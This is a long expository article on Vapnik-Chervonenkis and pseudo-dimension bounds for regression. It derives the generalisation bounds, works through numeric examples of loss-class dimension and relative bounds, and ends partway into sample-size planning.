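# Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds for regression: how much data a target error requires

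## What does the VC dimension of a regression model measure?

Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies how well a rule fitted to a sample predicts new cases. A VC bound limits how much a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. The limit depends on the sample size, the level of confidence, and the VC dimension, which measures how rich the set of candidate models is. Solving the bound for the sample size gives a number of examples that suffices for a target error.

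Regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, from other measurements. The VC dimension was originally defined for rules with only two possible answers. To extend it to regression, we choose a threshold at each data point and check whether the model's prediction is above or below it. The VC dimension of a regression model is the largest number of points for which thresholds can be chosen so that the model can produce every combination of above and below.

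Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began this work in the early 1960s at a control-science institute in Moscow. Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman (2015), in *Measures of Complexity*, trace it to the question of why a rule that makes no errors on its training examples should be expected to make few errors on new ones. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, with their colleague L. Dronfort, had an answer for finite sets of rules by 1964. They extended it to infinite sets in 1966, announced the result in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971.

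### Risk, empirical risk and least squares

A regression problem starts from n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a list of inputs and each y is the number to predict. The examples come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution P, and future cases also come from P. The bounds depend on both assumptions. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and applied to Twitter. Its accuracy may change drastically, and a bound computed from the newspaper sample is no longer valid.

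A predictor f assigns a number f(x) to every x. The usual penalty for a wrong prediction is the squared loss, (f(x) − y)². The *risk* of f is its expected loss on a new example,

R(f) = E[(f(x) − y)²],

and its *empirical risk* is its average loss on the training examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

An analyst wants a small R(f) but can calculate only R̂(f), because R(f) depends on the unknown P. In *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the analyst therefore minimises R̂(f) instead, fixing a model class F before seeing the data and then choosing the member of F with the smallest empirical risk. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) points out that least squares is ERM with the squared loss. Any theorem about ERM therefore also covers ordinary linear regression. Most of these theorems also need an upper limit M on the loss. For instance, M = 1 if labels and predictions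 lie between 0 and 1.

Write f̂ for the predictor that ERM chooses, f_F for the predictor in F with the lowest risk, and f\* for the function that gives the average y at each x. Under squared loss no predictor has lower risk than f\*. The risk of the chosen model splits into

R(f̂) = R(f\*) + [R(f_F) − R(f\*)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_F)].

R(f\*) is noise, the variation in y that no function of x can predict. The difference R(f_F) − R(f\*) is the approximation error, which comes from the choice of class. The difference R(f̂) − R(f_F) is the *excess risk*, which comes from having to find the best member of the class from only n examples.

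For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let y equal x² plus noise of variance 0.01. The best straight line is x − 1/6, and its mean squared distance from the curve is 1/180, or about 0.0056. The minimum risk for a straight line is therefore about 0.0156, however many examples the analyst has. Adding an x² term to the model lowers that minimum to 0.01, but the analyst must then estimate three coefficients instead of two from the same data.

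VC theory bounds only the excess risk. It cannot bound the approximation error, because its guarantees hold for every distribution P, while the approximation error depends on how well the class suits the particular P. For example, the class of constant functions has a very small excess risk after a few dozen examples but is useless for most purposes. Bottou's *In hindsight* credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with separating approximation, which is a property of the model, from estimation, which is a property of the principle for choosing a function within the model, and computation, which is a property of the algorithm.

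### Why the training error of a chosen model is too low

For a predictor fixed in advance, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the true risk R(f), because it averages n independent losses that each have expected value R(f). Choosing the predictor using the same data biases the estimate. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. Each poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bull's-eye, but in a large enough group of them, at least one almost certainly will.

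A yes-or-no rule that is right half the time has a 1/1,024 probability of getting ten examples in a row correct. Among 1,000 such rules with independent guesses, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62 per cent. An analyst who picks the best of them will probably report a training error of zero for a rule whose true error rate is one half.

For least squares, the average training and test errors have exact formulas when the true relation is linear in the model's k coefficients, the noise has variance σ², and the test uses fresh labels at the same inputs. With n training examples, the model fits a fraction k/n of the noise variance on average. The empirical risk averages σ²(1 − k/n), while the squared error on the fresh labels averages σ²(1 + k/n). With 10 coefficients, 50 examples and σ² = 1, the empirical risk averages 0.8 and the error on fresh labels averages 1.2. When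 k reaches n, the curve passes through every training point and the empirical risk is zero, whatever the labels were.

Seldin gives an extreme example of this, with a population of 2n students and a class that contains every possible mapping from a student's number to "born on an even day" or "born on an odd day". Some mapping in the class fits any n observations perfectly. But at least half the students are unobserved, and the chosen mapping can do no better than chance on them, so its overall expected error rate is at least one quarter, however large n is.

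The theory needs a count of the candidates that behave differently on the data, rather than of all candidates, because similar candidates tend to get lucky on the same data. If the 1,000 worthless rules above all gave the same answers, the chance that any of them had a perfect record would still be 1/1,024. Counting every candidate also fails for regression, because there are infinitely many straight lines even with a single input.

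### Shattering and the growth function

The count is simplest for functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Each such function assigns a pattern of n labels to a set of n points. At most 2ⁿ patterns exist, so even an infinite class of functions can behave in only finitely many ways on those points. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) defines the *growth function* G(n) as the largest number of patterns that the class produces on any set of n points.

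Their first example is the class of thresholds on a line: label a point 1 if x ≤ a, and 0 otherwise, where a can be any real number. On the points 1, 2 and 3, moving a from left to right produces only the patterns 000, 100, 110 and 111. In general, the class produces G(n) = n + 1 patterns on n distinct points. At the other extreme, the class that labels points 1 inside an arbitrary open set and 0 outside it produces all 2ⁿ patterns for every n.

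A class *shatters* a set of points if it produces every possible pattern on them. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they shatter any single point but can never label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1.

A half-plane classifier divides the plane with a straight line and labels every point on one side 1 and every point on the other 0. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labeled in all eight possible ways. Three points in a row cannot, because no half-plane contains the outer two without the middle one. But as Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the definition requires only that *some* set of the given size allow every labeling, so the triangle is enough to establish a dimension of at least three. Showing that the dimension is no higher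 requires an argument about every arrangement of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no half-plane contains those three without it. If the four form a convex quadrilateral, no half-plane contains two opposite corners without at least one of the others. If three or more lie in a row, the argument about the middle point applies again. The VC dimension of half-planes is therefore 3, and with k inputs instead of two it is k + 1.

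Vapnik and Chervonenkis count the patterns for linear rules by treating rules as points and data points as lines. They use half-planes that exclude the origin, so two coefficients specify each rule. Each data point then corresponds to a line in the plane of coefficient pairs, which separates the rules that label the point 1 from those that label it 0. These lines divide the plane into pieces, and all rules in the same piece label the data identically. Since n lines create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, linear rules of this kind can produce at most 56 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns on ten points.

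### The Sauer-Shelah lemma

Growth as slow as this is the general rule for classes of finite dimension. By the *Sauer-Shelah lemma*, a class with VC dimension d satisfies

G(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of n. For n ≥ d ≥ 1 the sum is at most (en/d)ᵈ, with e ≈ 2.718. So the growth function equals 2ⁿ up to n = d, and from there on it stays below a polynomial of degree d. There is no intermediate case: no class has a growth function that rises more slowly than 2ⁿ and yet faster than every polynomial.

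The proof is by induction on the number of points. Each pattern on the first n − 1 points extends to the last point in either one way or both. G(n) is therefore at most the number of patterns on n − 1 points plus the number of those patterns that extend both ways. If the patterns that extend both ways shatter a set, the whole class shatters that set with the last point added, so these patterns can shatter at most d − 1 points. If the lemma holds for n − 1 points, the two counts are at most its sums for dimensions d and d − 1. By Pascal's rule, C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1), these add up to the sum for n points and dimension d.

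The table below shows the values for d = 3, the VC dimension of half-planes. The last column is the exact count for half-planes when no three points lie on a line.

| Points n | All patterns, 2ⁿ | Limit from the lemma, d = 3 | Half-planes, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 | 92 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 | 382 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 | 9,902 |

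At 100 points, the lemma allows at most 166,751 of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, which is still almost seventeen times as many as half-planes can produce. The simpler expression (en/d)ᵈ is looser, at about 744,000. These overestimates affect the bounds less than they affect the count, because the bounds contain the logarithm of the count divided by n. The natural logarithm of 166,751 is about 12, while that of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69. As n grows, (d·ln n)/n shrinks to zero, whereas the corresponding term for all 2ⁿ patterns, (n·ln 2)/n, stays at ln 2.

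The 1971 paper has a cruder polynomial, nᵈ⁺¹ + 1. Norbert Sauer published the sharp form in 1972, after Paul Erdős asked him the question, and Saharon Shelah's paper on mathematical logic from the same year also contains the result. Bottou points out in his web note *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* that the lemma already appears, without proof, in the 1968 announcement. He thinks the difference between the versions has little effect on learning theory.

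### From labels to numbers: the pseudo-dimension

A regression model outputs numbers, so it needs thresholds to turn them into label patterns. The standard construction gives each input its own threshold. A class of real-valued functions shatters the inputs x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds t₁, …, tₘ such that, for every combination of "above" and "below", the class contains a function whose value at each xᵢ is on the specified side of tᵢ. The *pseudo-dimension* is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. The thresholds must stay fixed across all combinations, because shattering would be trivial if they could change for each one.

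Mohri's *Foundations of Machine Learning* gives an equivalent definition in terms of labels. Each function f becomes a rule that labels a pair (x, t) 1 if f(x) > t and 0 otherwise. The pairs labeled 1 form the region under the graph of f, and the pseudo-dimension of the class is the VC dimension of these regions. According to the thesis *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), David Pollard essentially defined the pseudo-dimension in 1984, and David Haussler named it in 1992.

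Straight lines in one input, f(x) = wx + b, have pseudo-dimension 2. Given two points at different inputs, a line can pass above or below each in any combination, because it can take any two values at those inputs. With three points, at least one combination is always impossible. If the middle point lies on or above the segment joining the outer two, a line that passes below both outer points cannot pass above the middle one. If it lies below the segment, a line that passes above both outer points cannot pass below the middle one.

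The same reasoning applies to every model that is linear in its coefficients. If F is the k-dimensional vector space of all combinations w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_kφ_k(x) of k linearly independent functions φ₁, …, φ_k, then its pseudo-dimension is k.

The VC dimension is at least k. Because the φs are linearly independent, there are k inputs at which the k × k matrix of values φⱼ(xᵢ) is invertible. The coefficients can then be chosen to produce any list of k values at those inputs, including lists with every combination of signs. So if a peg is placed at height zero at each of these inputs, the model can pass above any subset of the pegs and below the rest.

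*It is at most k.* Take any k + 1 inputs and any pegs. The lists (f(x₁), …, f(xₖ₊₁)) fill a space of at most k dimensions inside a space of k + 1, so some numbers c₁, …, cₖ₊₁, not all zero, satisfy Σ cᵢ f(xᵢ) = 0 for every f in F. It follows that

Σ cᵢ (f(xᵢ) − tᵢ) = −Σ cᵢ tᵢ,

and the right-hand side is the same number for every f. Now consider a function that passes above the pegs with positive cᵢ and below all the others. Every term on the left is then zero or positive. For a function that passes above the pegs with negative cᵢ and below all the others, every term is zero or negative. At least one of the two sums differs from zero, so they cannot both equal the same fixed number, and the class lacks at least one of the two combinations.

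*Learning Internal Representations* credits the theorem to Richard Dudley (1978). *Modeling the Uncertainty in Complex Engineering Systems* gives a version in which a fixed function represents the heights tᵢ. Adding this function to every member of a k-dimensional space of functions leaves the VC dimension of the sets where the functions are positive at k.

For linear models, the dimension is the number of coefficients. A cubic polynomial in one input has dimension 4. A linear regression on ten inputs with an intercept has dimension 11, which matches Mohri's N + 1 for N inputs. The functions φ can be arbitrarily curved, as long as the coefficients enter linearly.

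The pseudo-dimension does not depend on scale. Restricting all of a linear model's coefficients to between −0.001 and 0.001 leaves its pseudo-dimension unchanged, because the model's output can be above or below a threshold by any amount, however small. The fat-shattering dimension, a variant that requires the output to clear each threshold by a specified margin, does depend on such limits.

Vapnik's own VC dimension for real-valued functions also uses thresholding, but with a single height for all the points, whereas the pseudo-dimension allows a different height at each point. The two definitions agree for linear functions with an intercept, because the intercept absorbs the common height. They differ for the non-decreasing functions of one input. These have dimension 1 by Vapnik's definition, since cutting such a function at any height leaves a threshold on the line. Their pseudo-dimension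 is infinite, because if the chosen heights increase from left to right, a non-decreasing function can pass just above or just below each one independently of the rest.

Either definition applies to any class of real-valued functions. The regression bounds use the dimension of the *loss class*, which contains, for each predictor, the function that maps an example to that predictor's loss on it. In Mohri's regression theorem, for instance, d is the pseudo-dimension of the loss class.

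### The dimension is not a count of parameters

The agreement between dimension and coefficients ends with linear models. The standard counterexample has a single parameter: the functions sin(ωx), with label 1 where the sine is positive and 0 elsewhere. Its VC dimension is infinite, and an explicit recipe proves it. Place the points at x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.01, x₃ = 0.001 and so on, as many as desired. For labels y₁, …, yₘ of any kind, set

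ω = π · (1 + Σᵢ (1 − yᵢ) · 10ⁱ).

Suppose the desired labels are 1, 0, 1. Only the second label is zero, so ω = π(1 + 100) = 101π. At the first point the sine is sin(10.1π) = sin(0.1π), which is positive. At the second it is sin(1.01π), which is negative, and at the third it is sin(0.101π), which is positive. The recipe works for any number of points because each label has its own decimal digit in ω/π. At the point xⱼ, the digits for later points add whole turns to the angle, which don't change the sine. The digit for xⱼ itself adds half a turn if the label is 0 and nothing if it is 1. The digits for earlier points, together with the leading 1, add less than an eighth of a half-turn, which is too little to change the sign.

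With all the thresholds set to zero, the same construction shows that the regression model f(x) = sin(ωx) has infinite pseudo-dimension. An analyst who finds a frequency ω that puts the sine on the correct side of zero at 50 such points learns nothing from this, because for any 50 labels there is a frequency that works.

The VC dimension can also be smaller than the number of parameters. The model f(x) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀₀)x has a hundred parameters but a VC dimension of 1, because only their sum affects the prediction. Vapnik concludes that a method's ability to generalise depends on notions of capacity "more sophisticated" than the number of free parameters.

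The sine gets its capacity from the unlimited range of ω. Each further point in the recipe needs a frequency about ten times as high. Suppose instead that the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that ω runs only from 0 to 1,000π. As ω increases, the label of any one point changes at most 1,000 times, so m points can receive at most 1,000m + 1 different patterns. Shattering them requires 2ᵐ patterns. For m = 13 that is 8,192, which is within the limit of 13,001, but for m = 14 it is 16,384, which exceeds the limit of 14,001. The VC dimension is therefore now at most 13, although the class still has one parameter.

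## How does the bound combine training error, complexity and confidence?

The bound for regression adds two terms to the empirical risk. One grows with the dimension of the loss class and the other with the required confidence. Both shrink as the sample grows. The proof starts with a single predictor, extends to finite classes and then infinite classes of yes-or-no losses, and ends with losses that take any value between 0 and M.

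### One predictor fixed in advance

Suppose the analyst chose the predictor f before seeing the data. Its losses on the n examples are then independent numbers between 0 and M, each with expected value R(f). Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits the chance that the average of such numbers falls far below their expected value:

P(R(f) − R̂(f) > t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin. With probability at least 1 − δ,

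R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The probability is over random draws of the training set, so with δ = 0.05 the inequality holds for at least 95 per cent of the training sets the analyst might have drawn. The lecture notes *Some Statistical Learning Theory* calculate the margin for this δ and M = 1 as 0.39 for 10 examples, 0.12 for 100, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000.

The inequality does not cover a predictor that the analyst chose using the same data. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi point out in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that it fails on different samples for different predictors, so in a large class it can fail for some predictor on almost any sample.

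### A finite class

A margin that holds for every predictor at once also holds for the chosen one. For a class of N predictors, such a margin follows from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the N gaps exceeds t is therefore at most N·exp(−2nt²/M²), and with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor in the class satisfies

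R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + M·√((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The margin depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. With 1,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039 for one predictor, 0.070 for a thousand and 0.092 for a million. For the 1,000 worthless rules tested on ten examples in the previous section, it is 0.70, so a rule with a perfect record there could still have a true error rate of one half.

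For an infinite class ln N is infinite, and the inequality is useless.

### An infinite class and the ghost sample

Replacing N with the growth function G(n), which counts only the predictors that behave differently on the data, takes an extra step. Two predictors with identical losses on the training set can still have different risks, because risk depends on the whole distribution. The proof therefore compares the training set with a second set of n examples from the same distribution, the *ghost sample*, instead of with the distribution itself. This reduces the problem to finitely many points. The ghost sample is used only in the proof, so the analyst never collects it.

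The constants in the regression bound come from the version of this argument that Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, gives for losses equal to 0 or 1. It follows the largest gap in the class,

Φ = sup_f [R(f) − R̂(f)],

where "sup" means the largest value over all f in the class, or the limit of the values if there is no largest.

Replacing one training example changes each R̂(f) by at most 1/n, and so it changes Φ by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity that no single example can change by much. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

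Φ ≤ E[Φ] + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is exactly the margin for one fixed predictor. Richness of the class can therefore affect only the average gap, E[Φ].

To bound that average, write R̂′(f) for the empirical risk on the ghost sample. Its expected value is R(f), and the largest of several averages is at most the average of the largest, so E[Φ] is at most the expected value of sup_f [R̂′(f) − R̂(f)]. The i-th ghost example and the i-th training example have the same distribution, which means that swapping them leaves this expected value unchanged. Let a fair coin decide each swap, with σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Separating the ghost losses from the training losses then gives

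E[Φ] ≤ 2·E[sup_f (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ·ℓ_f(zᵢ)],

where ℓ_f(zᵢ) is the loss of f on the i-th example. The expected value on the right is the *Rademacher complexity* of the loss class. It is large if, for most lists of random signs, some predictor has high losses where the signs are positive and low losses where they are negative.

The class produces at most G(n) patterns of losses on n given examples. Each loss can be written as (1 + sᵢ)/2, with sᵢ = 1 for a loss of 1 and sᵢ = −1 for a loss of 0. The constant term 1/2 contributes nothing on average because the random signs σᵢ have mean zero. The Rademacher complexity is therefore half the expected maximum of (1/n)·Σ σᵢsᵢ over the patterns.

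Pascal Massart's lemma bounds this maximum. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials for the individual patterns, and each of those has an expected value of at most exp(λ²n/2). Taking logarithms,

E[max Σᵢ σᵢsᵢ] ≤ (ln G(n))/λ + λn/2.

The best choice is λ = √(2·ln G(n)/n), which makes the right-hand side √(2n·ln G(n)). Dividing by n, halving for the change to ±1 and doubling for the two samples leaves E[Φ] ≤ √(2·ln G(n)/n). Since G(n) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ for n ≥ d by the Sauer-Shelah lemma,

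E[Φ] ≤ √(2d·ln(en/d)/n).

The classical argument also uses a ghost sample, but it applies the union bound to the patterns on all 2n points and loses half of the gap when it replaces the risk with the error on the ghost sample. It bounds the probability of a gap larger than ε by 4G(2n)·exp(−nε²/8), so the margin is √((8d·ln(2en/d) + 8·ln(4/δ))/n). For d = 10, n = 20,630 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.195, compared with 0.100 from the newer argument.

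### From yes-or-no losses to regression

A squared loss can take any value between 0 and M, but thresholds turn it into a collection of yes-or-no losses. A loss of 0.3 exceeds every threshold from 0 up to 0.3 and none from there on, so the length of the range of thresholds that it exceeds is 0.3. In general, a loss ℓ between 0 and M equals the integral, over t from 0 to M, of a function that is 1 while ℓ > t and 0 otherwise. Averaging over examples gives

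R(f) − R̂(f) = ∫₀ᴹ [P(ℓ_f > t) − P̂(ℓ_f > t)] dt,

where P̂(ℓ_f > t) is the fraction of training examples on which the loss of f exceeds t.

Mohri's *Regression* bounds this integral by M times the largest difference at any threshold, then applies the bound for yes-or-no losses. That step needs care because the worst threshold can differ between predictors. The relevant family therefore contains a rule for every pair of predictor and threshold, and its VC dimension can exceed the pseudo-dimension of the loss class. For example, a class with a single predictor has pseudo-dimension 0, since one function cannot be both above and below the same fixed height. But moving the threshold past the loss on one example changes that example's label, so the larger family has dimension 1. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (Lauer, 2023) uses the larger family's dimension and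 treats the threshold as an extra parameter.

The pseudo-dimension is enough if the integral goes inside the Rademacher complexity. The largest value of an integral is at most the integral of the largest values, so the proof can treat one fixed threshold at a time. For a fixed t, the rules "the loss exceeds t" have a VC dimension of at most d, the pseudo-dimension of the loss class, because the pseudo-dimension allows any choice of heights, including the same height at every example. Each threshold therefore contributes at most √(2d·ln(en/d)/n) to the average gap, and integrating from 0 to M multiplies this by M. Replacing one example can now change Φ by M/n, so the confidence term is also multiplied by M.

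With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor f in the model class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + M·√(2d·ln(en/d)/n) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

for n ≥ d, where d is the pseudo-dimension of the loss class.

### What each term contributes

Only the first term, the empirical risk, depends on the data. An analyst can calculate the other two before collecting any data, from the planned sample size, the function class, the range of the loss and the chosen confidence.

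The inequality holds for all predictors in the class at once, so it covers whichever one the analyst ends up with, including one from an optimisation that stopped early or got stuck. Lauer points out that this matters for losses whose exact minimiser is hard to find.

The second term accounts for choosing the function from a class. With d = 10, n = 20,630 and M = 1, it is 0.0915. Doubling d to 20 raises it to 0.124. The term does not depend on the distribution of the inputs or on how the labels relate to them, so it has to be large enough for the worst distribution. On an easier one, the actual gap between training error and expected error may be much smaller.

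The third term accounts for the confidence level, and it is small. In the same example with δ = 0.05 it is 0.0085, so the second and third terms add up to 0.100. If the analyst tolerates a failure probability of only one in a million, the third term rises to 0.018 and the total to 0.110. Reducing the probability of failure 50,000-fold therefore increases the margin by only about a tenth. The increase is small because the exponential in Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities makes large deviations improbable so fast that a slightly larger margin excludes most of those that remain. In addition, ln(1/δ) is in a separate term, so d does not multiply it. The bound cannot provide complete certainty, because the third term goes to infinity as δ goes to 0.

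The upper limit M multiplies both terms. For squared loss, M is the square of the largest possible error, so if predictions can miss by up to 3 units, M is 9 and the margin in the example becomes 0.9 squared units. Changing the units makes no difference, since it rescales the risk and M by the same factor. A very large error widens the margin even if it almost never happens, because M has to cover it.

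The bound also limits the excess risk of ERM. The chosen predictor f̂ has an empirical risk no higher than that of f_F, the best predictor in the class. Its excess risk is therefore at most

[R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f_F) − R(f_F)].

The bound for the whole class covers the first bracket. Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor is enough for the second, because f_F does not depend on the data. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most M·√(2d·ln(en/d)/n) + 2M·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.110 in the example. Bousquet and colleagues instead bound both brackets by the largest deviation in the class, which is simpler but counts the complexity term twice.

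### The dimension of the loss class

The d in the bound is the pseudo-dimension of the losses, which is usually larger than that of the predictors. The simplest regression model predicts the same constant b for every case and has pseudo-dimension 1, but its squared losses (b − y)² have pseudo-dimension 2. These losses shatter two examples with labels 0 and 1 when both thresholds are 0.3. The constant b = 0.5 has a loss below 0.3 on both examples, b = 5 has a loss above 0.3 on both, b = 0 only on the second, and b = 1 only on the first. The losses cannot shatter three examples, which would require eight patterns. On each example, the loss is at or below its threshold only for b in a certain interval, and three intervals divide the line into at most seven regions.

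For linear predictors w·x with p inputs and no intercept, Lauer expands the square:

(w·x − y)² − t = Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ·(xᵢxⱼ) − 2·Σᵢ wᵢ·(y·xᵢ) + y² − t.

This expression is quadratic in the data but linear in a longer list of features: the p² products xᵢxⱼ, the p products y·xᵢ, and y². In a space with these p² + p + 1 coordinates, the examples whose loss exceeds t lie on one side of a plane. The VC dimension is therefore at most p² + p + 2, the VC dimension of half-spaces in that space. The true value may be lower, because the p² coefficients wᵢwⱼ cannot vary freely when the p numbers in w determine them all.

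A limit that grows only in proportion to p comes from looking at the two ways in which a prediction can miss. The squared loss exceeds t ≥ 0 exactly when the prediction lies above y + √t or below y − √t. In the space of inputs, labels and thresholds, the region where this happens is thus a union of two simpler regions, each with a boundary that is linear in the coefficients. With an intercept, the predictor has p + 1 coefficients, and each family of regions has VC dimension at most p + 1. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, each family produces at most (em/(p + 1))ᵖ⁺¹ patterns on m examples. A pattern from the first family and one from the second together fix the pattern of the union, so the loss class can produce no more patterns than the product of the two counts. Shattering m examples therefore requires

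2ᵐ ≤ (em/(p + 1))²⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾.

This fails once m exceeds about 9.3(p + 1).

| Inputs p | Quadratic embedding, p² + p + 2 | Two half-spaces, about 9.3(p + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 112 | 102 |
| 100 | 10,102 | 942 |

The two limits are close for 10 inputs, but for 100 inputs the limit from the embedding is more than ten times as high. Lauer's list contains both x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. Counting such pairs once would lower the limits from the embedding to 67 for 10 inputs and 5,152 for 100, so the embedding works better for models with few inputs and the half-spaces work better for models with many.

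The value of d changes the guarantee considerably. For a regression on ten inputs with an intercept, 20,630 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.258 with d = 102. Wrongly setting d to 11, the number of coefficients, would give a margin of 0.104. The guarantee applies to squared losses capped at M, because unrestricted linear predictions can have arbitrarily large errors. Capping the losses does not raise their dimension.

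Mohri also gives a way to avoid the loss class. If no error exceeds 1 in absolute value, squaring two errors at most doubles the difference between them. By the contraction lemma, the Rademacher complexity of the squared losses is therefore at most twice that of the predictors. For labels and predictions between 0 and 1, this makes the complexity term 2·√(2k·ln(en/k)/n), where k is the pseudo-dimension of the predictors. Clipping linear predictions to that range does not increase k, so k is at most 11 in the example and the total margin is 0.199. This is smaller than the margin from the half-spaces, but almost twice the margin from the naive count of coefficients.

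### A tighter bound for small training errors

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the losses but not their variance. The square of a loss between 0 and 1 is never larger than the loss itself, so the variance is at most the mean loss, R(f). For a yes-or-no rule with an error rate of 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the average loss over 10,000 examples is about 0.001, compared with 0.005 for a rule that is wrong half the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives both rules the same margin, which is wider than necessary for the first.

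Vapnik's relative bound corrects for this by dividing each gap by √R(f), which puts the fluctuations of good and bad predictors on a similar scale. For losses equal to 0 or 1, Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove that

P(sup_f [R(f) − R̂(f)]/√R(f) > ε) ≤ 4G(2n)·exp(−nε²/4).

They first add a small positive constant to R(f), so that a predictor with zero risk does not cause a division by zero.

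The factor of 4 comes from the ghost sample. When a predictor's empirical risk on the training set is far below its true risk, comparing the two samples reveals the gap only if the predictor's error rate on the ghost sample is typical or high. The number of errors in the ghost sample follows a binomial distribution, and it is at least its mean with probability above one quarter whenever the true error rate exceeds 1/n. According to Cortes and colleagues, earlier proofs of the relative bound, including Vapnik's, relied on this fact although nobody in the machine learning literature had proved it. Greenberg and Mohri proved it in 2013.

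Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and applying the Sauer-Shelah lemma to 2n points gives ε² = E, where

E = (4/n)·[d(ln(2n/d) + 1) − ln(δ/4)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √(E·R(f)) for every predictor in the class. The unknown risk appears on both sides, but the inequality is quadratic in √R(f). Solving it gives

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + (E/2)·(1 + √(1 + 4R̂(f)/E)).

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, give the bound in this form for classification, and Vapnik states it for any class of losses between fixed limits. The bound for losses again follows from the classification bound at each threshold. At threshold t, the gap between P(ℓ_f > t) and P̂(ℓ_f > t) is at most √(E·P(ℓ_f > t)). For losses between 0 and 1, integrating over t shows that the gap between R(f) and the training error is at most √(E·R(f)), because an average of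 square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. This argument uses all thresholds at once, so d must now be Vapnik's own dimension, that of the family of all pairs of predictor and threshold. For linear regression, the limits p² + p + 2 and 9.3(p + 1) also apply to this dimension. If M is not 1, the analyst divides the losses by M, applies the bound and multiplies the result by M.

The added term shrinks faster when the empirical risk R̂ is small. When R̂ is 0, the square root equals 1 and the added term is E, which falls like d/n apart from a logarithm. When R̂ is much larger than E, the added term is close to √(E·R̂) and falls like √(d/n). The table compares the margins for d = 10, M = 1 and δ = 0.05.

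| Examples n | First bound | Relative bound, R̂ = 0 | Relative bound, R̂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.374 | 0.269 | 0.403 |
| 10,000 | 0.138 | 0.036 | 0.105 |
| 20,630 | 0.100 | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| 100,000 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.032 |

As the number of examples grows from 10,000 to 100,000, the bound's relative margin shrinks by a factor of about 8 if the empirical risk is 0, but only about 3 if it is 0.2. Noise in the labels normally keeps the empirical risk of a regression well above zero, so the margin usually shrinks at the slower rate.

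The relative bound has larger constants and is sometimes looser than the first bound, as it is with 1,000 examples and an empirical risk of 0.2. With 20,630 examples, it is looser only when the empirical risk is above about 0.43. If the labels lie between 0 and 1, a sensible regression never has an empirical risk that high, because predicting 0.5 for every case keeps the squared loss at or below 0.25.

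Lee and Cherkassky illustrate the relative bound's advantage with d/n = 0.1, where a term of order d/n is about 10 per cent and one of order √(d/n) is about 33 per cent. The comparison assumes that the training error is close to zero, because otherwise the relative bound is also of order √(d/n). It also leaves out the constants and the logarithm. With them, E is at least 1.6 at this ratio. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the relative bound then guarantees nothing, even if the training error is zero.

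An added term of order d/n is possible for any empirical risk if the analyst accepts a multiple of that risk in place of the risk itself. Cortes and colleagues show that for any v > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor satisfies

R(f) ≤ (1 + v)·R̂(f) + ((1 + v)/v)·E.

With v = 0.1 and an empirical risk of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.22 + 11E. At 100,000 examples this equals 0.270, while the relative bound gives 0.232. More data reduce 11E quickly, but the guarantee never falls below 0.22, so the relative bound remains better in the long run.

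## How many examples does a target error require?

To plan a sample, an analyst chooses a target error ε and looks for the smallest n at which the two terms added to the empirical risk total no more than ε:

M·√(2d·ln(en/d)/n) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ≤ ε.

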